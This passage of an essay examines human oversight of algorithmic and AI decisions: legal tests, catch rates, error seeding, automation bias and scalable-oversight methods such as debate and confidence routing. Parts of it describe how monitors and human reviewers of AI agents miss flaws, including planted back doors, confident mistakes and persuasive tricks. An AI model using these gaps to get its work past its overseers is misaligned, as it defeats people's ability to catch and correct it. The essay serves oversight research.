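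The ICO's most recent detailed guidance on this question is a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published on March 31. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the ICO expects active and genuine involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. In a draft impact assessment that May, the ICO (2026) cited evidence that organisations were applying the idea of human involvement inconsistently. The law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance by the end of the year, but on November 13 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called it "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice is due to follow.

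### Green's case against human oversight rules

Even a strict test of meaningful involvement fails if people can't provide the oversight it requires. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight, and that the rules therefore make faulty systems look safe.

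Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

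Green makes a similar argument about overrides. Some guidance treats a decision as automated if the reviewer agrees with the software too often. But people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, so a rule that rewards disagreement may make decisions worse. If officials trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to overrule it regularly, he says, they should improve it or stop using it.

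The evidence from courts mostly supports Green, since most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm. But he overstates the case if he means human review never works. He acknowledges that the call screeners in Allegheny County followed faulty scores less often than correct ones, and the Dane County judge did better than automatic compliance would have. People can sometimes provide useful oversight, but an agency can't assume its own staff will.

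### The moral crumple zone

Second, Green argues that oversight rules make scapegoats of frontline staff, who become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", while the agency leaders and vendors who shaped the system escape responsibility.

Detroit police once arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time, according to Green. The department's leaders had also chosen to use it in a largely Black city, although such systems were known to be less accurate on Black faces.

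The officers were partly to blame, since they could have investigated more thoroughly. But disciplining them didn't change the choice of software, so the next officer would get equally unreliable matches. Requiring a human sign-off makes this outcome more likely, because it guarantees there will be a person to blame.

### Review before adoption

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. His proposal has two stages.

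First, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green would prohibit some uses, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency considers how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances. A reliable algorithm applying fixed rules could run with little human involvement, while an unreliable one should have no part in a decision that needs discretion. If the agency wants people and software to decide together, it has to show by experiment that the combination works, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use it. It also needs a plan to monitor the combination afterwards.

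Second, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the algorithm until it has approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something like this for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's consent.

The council's review is a better way to catch a bad filter than checking one case at a time, but the council's approval is also a sign-off. The agency that wants the software writes the report, and councillors may have no other evidence about the software. The review would work much better if someone independent ran the experiments. Green's proposal also covers only governments, so it wouldn't have applied to Cigna or Uber.

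One reply to Green is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. A person can listen to an explanation that the software cannot record, such as a driver's account of why their ratings fell, and can make an exception when a rule produces an absurd result. Green accepts much of this, and cites Reuben Binns's argument that justice in individual cases requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics or context. He wants people to make such decisions, with algorithms involved only if they demonstrably help.

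The reply is a good reason to keep people in these decisions, but not to keep a nominal sign-off. A reviewer can't give the driver a hearing without hearing from them, or exercise discretion while confirming hundreds of cases an hour. An organisation can also offer a hearing separately when someone contests a decision, as the Digital Services Act requires platforms to do for complaints. Green objects to relying on that alone because people have to ask for the hearing after the harm has begun, and many won't know how.

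Another reply is that somebody should have to answer for each decision. That is reasonable if the person can explain the decision and had the power to change it. Otherwise the person becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over, and whoever chose the software should answer for the decision instead.

### The legal tests and the five conditions

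| Condition | GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | UK Act and draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Partly: a case that no person sees counts as automated | No duty to check dropped cases | Partly, as under Article 22 |
| Independent evidence | Indirectly: heavy reliance on a score counts as automated | Not required | Indirectly: the extent of profiling matters |
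| Ability to tell right from wrong | Competence, in regulators' guidance | Competence and training | Not in the Act's definition |
| Power to act | Authority to override, in regulators' guidance | Authority, support, and the means to override or stop the system | Authority to change the decision before it takes effect |
| Correction of the filter | Left out | Left to the Act's separate rules on monitoring | Left out |

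All three tests are strongest on power to act, which is the easiest condition to write into a job description. The AI Act also requires training but not coverage, so an employer's recruiters could oversee a shortlist very well while nobody looked at the applicants below it.

Those applicants have a stronger claim under Article 22 or the UK Act, because no person took part in rejecting them. But they first have to find out that software rejected them, which is harder than it was for Uber's drivers, who noticed when they could no longer work. Even if a challenge succeeds, it changes one decision, and the filter may go on making the same mistake.

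None of the tests requires an organisation to measure how many of the filter's errors its reviewers stop. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had the authority and timing that the UK guidance asks for, because they could block any command before it ran, but they approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

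## Measuring and improving a sign-off

Most organisations can already measure how often their reviewers approve the filter's proposals, because the software logs every decision. Like an override rate, this approval rate is very weak evidence of oversight. A reviewer who approves 97% of proposals might be rejecting exactly the bad ones, or might be rejecting 3% at random, which is useless.

### Catch rate and false rejections

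Two other rates describe what a reviewer contributes. The catch rate, c, is the share of bad proposals she rejects, and f is the share of good proposals she wrongly rejects. If a share b of all proposals are bad, then b(1 − c) of the total are bad ones she approves, and (1 − b)(1 − f) are good ones she approves. This gives:

bad share among approved proposals = b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

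Suppose 5% of proposals are bad and the reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of the good ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 proposals at three catch rates.

| Catch rate | Share of proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Bad share among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97.0% | 485 | 5.0% |
| 14% | 96.5% | 430 | 4.5% |
| 90% | 92.7% | 50 | 0.5% |

At a catch rate of 3%, the reviewer rejects good and bad proposals equally often, so the approved ones are no better than the original 10,000. At 14%, about the rate testers achieved in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, the approved proposals are only slightly better. Raising the catch rate from 14% to 90% cuts the share of bad proposals among those approved by a factor of eight but lowers the approval rate by only four percentage points.

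The approval rate also depends on how many bad proposals the filter lets through. If only 0.5% of proposals were bad, a reviewer who catches 90% of them would approve about 96.5% of all proposals, the same as the reviewer in the table who catches 14%. The approval rates alone wouldn't show which reviewer was checking.

False rejections can outweigh the benefit of a weak sign-off. In this example, the reviewer wrongly rejects 285 good proposals whatever her catch rate. If she catches 14% of bad proposals, she stops 70 of them, so the sign-off is worth having only if approving a bad proposal does at least four times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Wrongly approving a command that could delete a company's data probably does that much harm, but wrongly approving a $20 refund probably doesn't.

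Agreement can also be high because the software has changed the reviewers' minds. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* compares mental health service auditors' decisions before and after a language model began giving them recommendations. The overall pass rate rose only modestly. But on several items where the auditors nearly always agreed with the AI, the pass rate had changed a lot, and the change was spread across the auditors. Something else may have changed at the same time, but high agreement on those items is poor evidence that the AI was right.

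### Seeding errors

An organisation can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewers stop. Airports have long done this with threat image projection. Software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener it was a test. According to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, US clinical laboratories must likewise process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratories don't.

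AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors with planted failures. But Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research say nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. They propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and reporting the share that gets past both the monitors and the reviewers.

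Seeds added after the filter measure only the reviewer's performance. To measure the whole pipeline, including errors the filter drops, the seeds have to be added before the filter. Random audits of dropped cases are still needed, because seeds cover only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

Twenty seeded errors give a rough estimate of reviewers' catch rate, which is enough to tell a nominal sign-off from a serious one. If reviewers stop three of the 20, their true catch rate is probably between 3% and 38%. If they stop 18, it is probably between 68% and 99%.

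Comparing individual reviewers takes many more seeds. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million seeded images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They needed about 100 images per screener before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the last six months they needed 189, because most screeners were finding nearly all the seeds and their scores had bunched together. An employer who wants to retrain or penalise people based on their scores should demand higher reliability, which requires more seeds.

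### Seeds that are too easy

Seeds are useful only if they are about as hard to catch as real errors. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and the screeners found 79% of these, a lower rate than for the seeded images. Screeners with better seeded scores also did better on the real items. The scores were therefore good for comparing screeners, but they overestimated how many real threats the airport would stop.

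One reason is that some seeds look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of seeded images, and 24% showed visible flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), by the same researchers, tested how much such flaws matter by having 83 screeners search for the threats in 600 seeded images. Threats lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray were easier to spot, but those that passed through another object were not. Without the badly aligned images, the airport's measured miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

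The distortion may be larger for written work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so basic that the models immediately scored near the maximum. Making good errors required inserting mistakes and also deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. Someone who plants errors for human reviewers would probably face the same problem.

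The mistakes a person invents may also differ from those an AI makes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI errors may not resemble human ones, and that training an AI on human approval pushes it towards work that looks correct to human judges. If so, reviewers will catch invented errors more often than real ones. Past mistakes by the same filter would make better seeds. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record the defects they later discover in AI-generated work, along with whether and how a person had reviewed it. An organisation could collect its filter's mistakes in the same way, although the collection would still lack the errors nobody noticed.

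Seeding too often also distorts the results, because rare targets are easier to miss. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports lower detection when 2% of images contain a target than when 50% do. A test in which half the cases are seeds would therefore overstate how well reviewers detect rare errors. At the airport, the software put a threat into 2.9% of bags. With seeds in 2% of cases, a reviewer who handles 50 cases a day would need 100 working days to see 100 seeds.

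Seeded errors don't measure false rejections, and a reviewer could catch every seed by rejecting everything. The test should therefore include some cases known to be good. Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate for airport screeners because the airport's system added threats to real bags and kept only total counts of the other bags that screeners rejected.

### The pipeline against its parts

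Even if a reviewer has a good catch rate, testing whether the reviewer improves the pipeline requires comparing the filter alone, the reviewer alone, and both together.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, in standard deviations) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are directly relevant to sign-offs.

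The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team found both patterns with the same experimental design and equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
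| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. If so, the case for a sign-off weakens as filters improve, because more filters will outperform their reviewers.

The same researchers' October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI and shares almost no studies with the original. As in the original, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation across studies and may reflect other features of the experiments.

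AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. By the rule of three, the error rate could be as high as 10% even if the researchers found no errors in a sample. The new figures are therefore less certain than they look, but it is reassuring that they agree with the earlier, conventional analysis.

The two analyses mean that an organisation should measure how well the filter and the reviewer each perform alone before it assumes that the reviewer helps. It can measure the filter from its logged proposals, provided it can find out which were right. To measure the reviewer, it can hide the filter's output in a random share of cases, as the researchers in Dane County did with the judge. Neither analysis shows that human sign-off is a bad idea in general, because most measures of performance treat all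 errors alike, whereas a hospital might accept several needless tests to avoid one missed cancer.

### Forming a view first

A popular remedy for automation bias is to make reviewers decide before they see the software's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think.

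| Design | Correct ingredient, all meals | Correct ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. The designs didn't improve overall performance compared with showing the AI's suggestion at once, and participants found the system more complex. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't support deciding first over the other two.

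*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from having people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Thirty practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first, and the other half answered before seeing it and could then change their answer. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but made its accuracy fall from about 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten.

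Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The participants who decided before seeing the AI's answer were about as accurate on their own at the end as at the beginning, so they could have kept that accuracy by ignoring the AI. But many abandoned correct answers, and in the last block they finished with 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap could be due to chance, but the trial gives no sign that deciding first helped.

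The participants seem to have doubted themselves before the AI. Among those who decided first, confidence in their own initial answers fell sooner than trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had got worse, but when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said it had become less reliable.

A real malfunction would probably be less extreme, and a doctor would have a patient to examine. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording to give another clue that something was wrong, so it is unclear how much of the final drop came from the mismatch. The result still fits the mammography experiment in Milan, where radiologists also changed some correct readings to match altered advice.

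Having the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's result may be more useful for measurement. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting the changes from right to wrong as well as those from wrong to right. The first decisions also show how well the reviewer does alone. Collecting them for every case would take a lot of time, but a sample would be enough.

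### Withholding doubtful output

If wrong advice misleads reviewers, the software could withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians from nine US states, who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient can have any combination of them, and each needs its own treatment.

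Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. Half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the other half, the software withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that it "defers to you". The table covers only the diagnoses the AI got wrong and a few correct predictions that the researchers also withheld so that the system would be imperfect.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
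|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the missed ones. The clinicians had all ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction was not evidence for or against the condition, yet many seem to have taken it as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Radiologists made a similar mistake when they overlooked cancers that the software had left unmarked.

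This was close to a best case for withholding, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide what to hide. A real system has to estimate when it is wrong. However, missed treatments barely rose among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, so training might help. These clinicians were also more likely to be physicians, which could explain the difference instead.

### A second reader

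A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses. If each catches a share c of bad proposals, their mistakes are unrelated, and either can reject, then together they catch 1 − (1 − c)². Two reviewers who each catch 60% would together stop 84%, but two who each catch 14% would stop only 26%, so a second signature can't turn a nominal sign-off into real oversight. Wrong rejections add up in the same way. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of good proposals, together they reject nearly 6%.

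Real reviewers do worse than this formula predicts because they tend to miss the same hard cases. They will also do worse if the second reviewer can see what the first decided. The best evidence that a second reader is worth paying for comes from screening programmes in which two radiologists read independently. In the Australian data, such a system found far more cancers than the average single radiologist.

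The second reader could be another AI system, which is cheaper. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that software raised emergency specialists' performance on subtle cases of collapsed lung by 42.6 percentage points, but warns that wrong suggestions can harm junior doctors' performance the most. For checking written work, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that different language models catch surprisingly different errors, so combining them is worthwhile. The models may still share some blind spots with one another and with the system whose work they check.

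### Fewer decisions and more time

A reviewer who makes 480 decisions in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, but she would have ten if the organisation sent her only the 48 that matter most. Two findings from Claude Code support giving reviewers fewer, larger decisions. Testers' catch rate fell as they saw more prompts, and users reject plans far more often than single commands. But neither finding shows that larger decisions raise the catch rate, and a large decision can hide many small ones, as in the coin-flip trial of analysts.

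Reviewers therefore need to see large decisions while they can still change course easily. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish a list of decisions that only people may authorise, such as starting a large training run or deploying a model internally. The companies would then plant flawed proposals among those decisions and report how many of the planted proposals people reject. That test matters more than the list, because people can approve even important decisions without checking them.

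Reviewers also tire quickly. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport screeners in which detection of seeded threats began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. It fell by 2% at first, then faster as the shift went on. EU rules limit X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over that time.

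An employer can protect reviewers' time by limiting how many cases they receive and not paying them by volume. Making the software hold each case open for a minute would be less effective, since a reviewer with a long queue can spend that minute on something else.

### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge's warning about operators who lose their skills applies to reviewers too. She also pointed out in her 1983 paper that the first people to supervise an automated system had usually done the work by hand, so the system relied on skills their successors would never acquire. The operator has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine work.

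The best-known evidence from medical AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting adenomas in late 2021 (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

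Differences between the earlier and later patients might explain the result. More of the earlier patients were women, and although the researchers adjusted for this, other differences may remain. Zhou also points out that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Less effort from doctors who had got used to having help would look the same in the data as a loss of skill.

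A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The figures show how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
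|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the software than before it. The trial was large enough to suggest that a fall as steep as the Polish one is unlikely, but it can't exclude a smaller one. The result is less reassuring for the inexperienced doctors, who might have been expected to improve over the two years. Some of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. Another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, also points away from skill loss, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

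Skill loss from AI is therefore plausible but unproven, at least over months. It may be more likely where the software takes over the whole task. A doctor using polyp-detection software still steers the camera and examines the bowel, but a developer who approves an agent's code may stop writing any. Regularly handling cases without the software would keep reviewers in practice, and checking their results on those cases would reveal any decline. The colonoscopy studies don't show how many such cases a reviewer would need.

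## Scalable oversight that ends in human approval

Most of the reviewers discussed so far, such as radiologists and developers, could in principle do the work they approve themselves. Scalable oversight is for work that the reviewer can't do, or can't fully check, alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

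The problem affects how companies train AI as well as how people use it. Many language models learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If people can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, training rewards both. Most proposed remedies use AI to help people judge. The AI then selects some of what they see, which makes the arrangement a triage pipeline.

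AI companies already monitor their agents this way. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. That is about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

### Asking the model questions

Researchers can't grade an oversight method on questions that nobody can answer, so they often use sandwiching, an approach Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the researchers compare the results with the experts' answers.

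Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest method, an ordinary conversation with an unreliable AI assistant. Participants answered exam questions from many subjects and questions about a 5,000-word story they could consult for only five minutes.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
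| People with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |

People using the model clearly beat both the model and people alone. But these figures come from only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants in each group, who had done better unaided than the model. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do when overseeing a system that knows more than any expert.

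Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and offer a less encouraging explanation. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. A repeat of the experiment showed a larger gap, 3.6 against 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy can beat either the person or the model alone without anyone spotting a mistake by the model, and it will stop working once models know everything the participants know.

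The pattern is only suggestive, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. It also didn't appear in the story questions, where participants could check the model's claims against the text.

### Two studies of people checking an AI's answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own, using questions participants would know little about. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The model was right 75% of the time, and the researchers told participants that it was right most of the time but not always.

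In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to the model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the model gave when asked directly.

Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy (73% compared with 69%), but they were right more often on the questions the model got wrong and moved less towards the model's answer. Reading both sides therefore seems to have improved the catch rate, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

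Participants gave the right answer 72 times when the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from information it gave. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work well against a model that was consistently wrong or a competent liar.

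The second study gave people much more time and an outside source. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they estimated how likely each possible answer was, read the AI's answer, revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and revised them again. Half also received an AI-written list of things to look up.

The list didn't help. Participants who had it scored 73%, and those who didn't scored 74%. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse. The remaining 39 could earn a $15 bonus for each right answer, and among them the list made no significant difference. Experts thought only about 40% of the list's suggestions would point a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might have helped.

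The online research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong and even with the bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A participant who found a source supporting one claim in the answer may have counted it as support for the conclusion. Some of these questions may also have been likely to mislead anyone who searched for them. Either way, access to independent evidence wasn't enough, because the AI's answer came first and could influence what people looked for and how they read it.

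Ten more people answered the same questions with web search and no AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as the others, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer held the others back, but it doesn't seem to have helped them much.

### What the AI selects

More elaborate methods give the AI a larger part in preparing the decision.

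| Method | What the AI selects | Coverage | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques | Which flaws to point out | Full, if the person also reads the work | The work itself |
| Debate | Which arguments and evidence to present | Whatever either debater raises | Any sources the judge can check |
| Recursive reward modelling | Which findings about each part to report | Mostly through AI helpers' reports | Little, unless the person also checks some parts |
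| Confidence routing | Which cases a person judges | Only cases where the AI is unsure | Good, if the person works without the AI's answer |
| AI-screened plans | Which options remain | Only the surviving options | Often just the AI's reasons |

In each method, the person has the final say on the cases they see, which partly meets the fourth condition, power to act. Under confidence routing, however, the AI decides all the other cases. A judge of a debate or of screened plans may have to choose from what the AI offers, like voters who face a single spending proposal. When a company trains the AI on the verdicts, these methods also provide an unusually direct form of correction, the fifth condition, because each verdict changes what the AI does later. Experiments are needed to determine whether the help lets people tell right from wrong, the third condition.

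### Critiques and debate

An AI critique points out possible flaws in a piece of work, and a person decides whether they are real. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critic sometimes invented problems. A reviewer who reads the work can often dismiss an invented flaw. Flaws the critic leaves out are probably more dangerous, since radiologists often overlooked cancers that software hadn't marked.

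A person may also add little to a good AI critic. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed individual people at reviewing, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Its central assumption is that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Each debater has a reason to bring up whatever the other leaves out, so debate could reduce the coverage problem that a single adviser creates. But the judge still won't learn about an important fact if neither debater mentions it.

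The newest evidence from human judges is mildly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people answered a question about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

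Part of the improvement could reflect the low starting point, because judges who began at 41% would have gained nine points by guessing. The percentages are consistent with 53 correct answers out of 92, which isn't clearly better than a coin flip. Carro and colleagues also report 61% accuracy when they add judges who read a debate before a group discussion, and that result, from a larger sample, is harder to attribute to chance.

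Voting helped more. When the researchers combined several judges' answers, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussing the debate as a group added nothing, so the benefit seems to come from combining separate judgments. Debate was less dependable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a change that wasn't statistically significant.

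A single adviser that is wrong half the time is also easy to beat, and most AI systems that people consult are right much more often. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare debate with an adviser that gives the answer it favours. In 2025 they knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten a modern adviser of this kind.

Debate also gives rhetoric an advantage. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a persuasive trick: jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or repeated emphasis on an early impression. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.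 The experiment was too small to show an effect for any single trick.

The effect may be smaller in typical debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated versions that had already swayed at least one AI judge. But training a debater to win would similarly select for persuasive versions.

### Splitting a task into parts

A person who can't judge a long piece of work alone might be able to judge it with AI helpers. In recursive reward modelling, people train helpers to evaluate simpler tasks, then use those helpers to evaluate harder ones. For example, someone assessing a 500-page safety report could have one helper check the statistics, another the citations and a third the test procedures. The person would have trained each helper on shorter documents that people can check unaided.

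The person then reads the helpers' findings instead of most of the report. If ten helpers are each right 95% of the time, independently of one another, all ten will be right about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The method therefore needs very reliable helpers, or a way to notice when one has failed.

None of the recent human experiments tests the full method, but two test the related idea of splitting a question into subtasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a model divided each question, answered the parts it was confident about, left the rest to a person, and combined the answers. On questions where the model had low confidence, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points for finding facts and by 25 for understanding long stories.

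It didn't rise on three tests of spotting deception. Xu and colleagues think the model split the task into questions about the conversation's topic, not about whether the AI in it was being deceptive. The person then answered sensible questions that had little to do with the danger. This is a coverage failure, because the model that wrote the subtasks left out checking for deception.

Splitting a task can also leave people with almost nothing to do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which the model filled in answers it was confident about and the person could edit them. On a test of cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank.

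### Sending people the doubtful cases

Confidence routing lets the AI decide cases when it is sure and sends the rest to people. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested it on the task of rating 1,918 AI-written sentences as accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

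The percentages also show where the AI's mistakes were.

| | Sentences | AI's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| AI confident, so no person looks | 1,638 | about 125 |
| AI unsure, so people decide | 280 | about 111 |
| Total | 1,918 | about 236 |

More than half of the mistakes were in sentences that no person would see. Even perfect human raters could have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%. Routing is a sensible use of people's time, but it means they don't see the AI's confident mistakes, which may be the ones an overseer most needs to know about.

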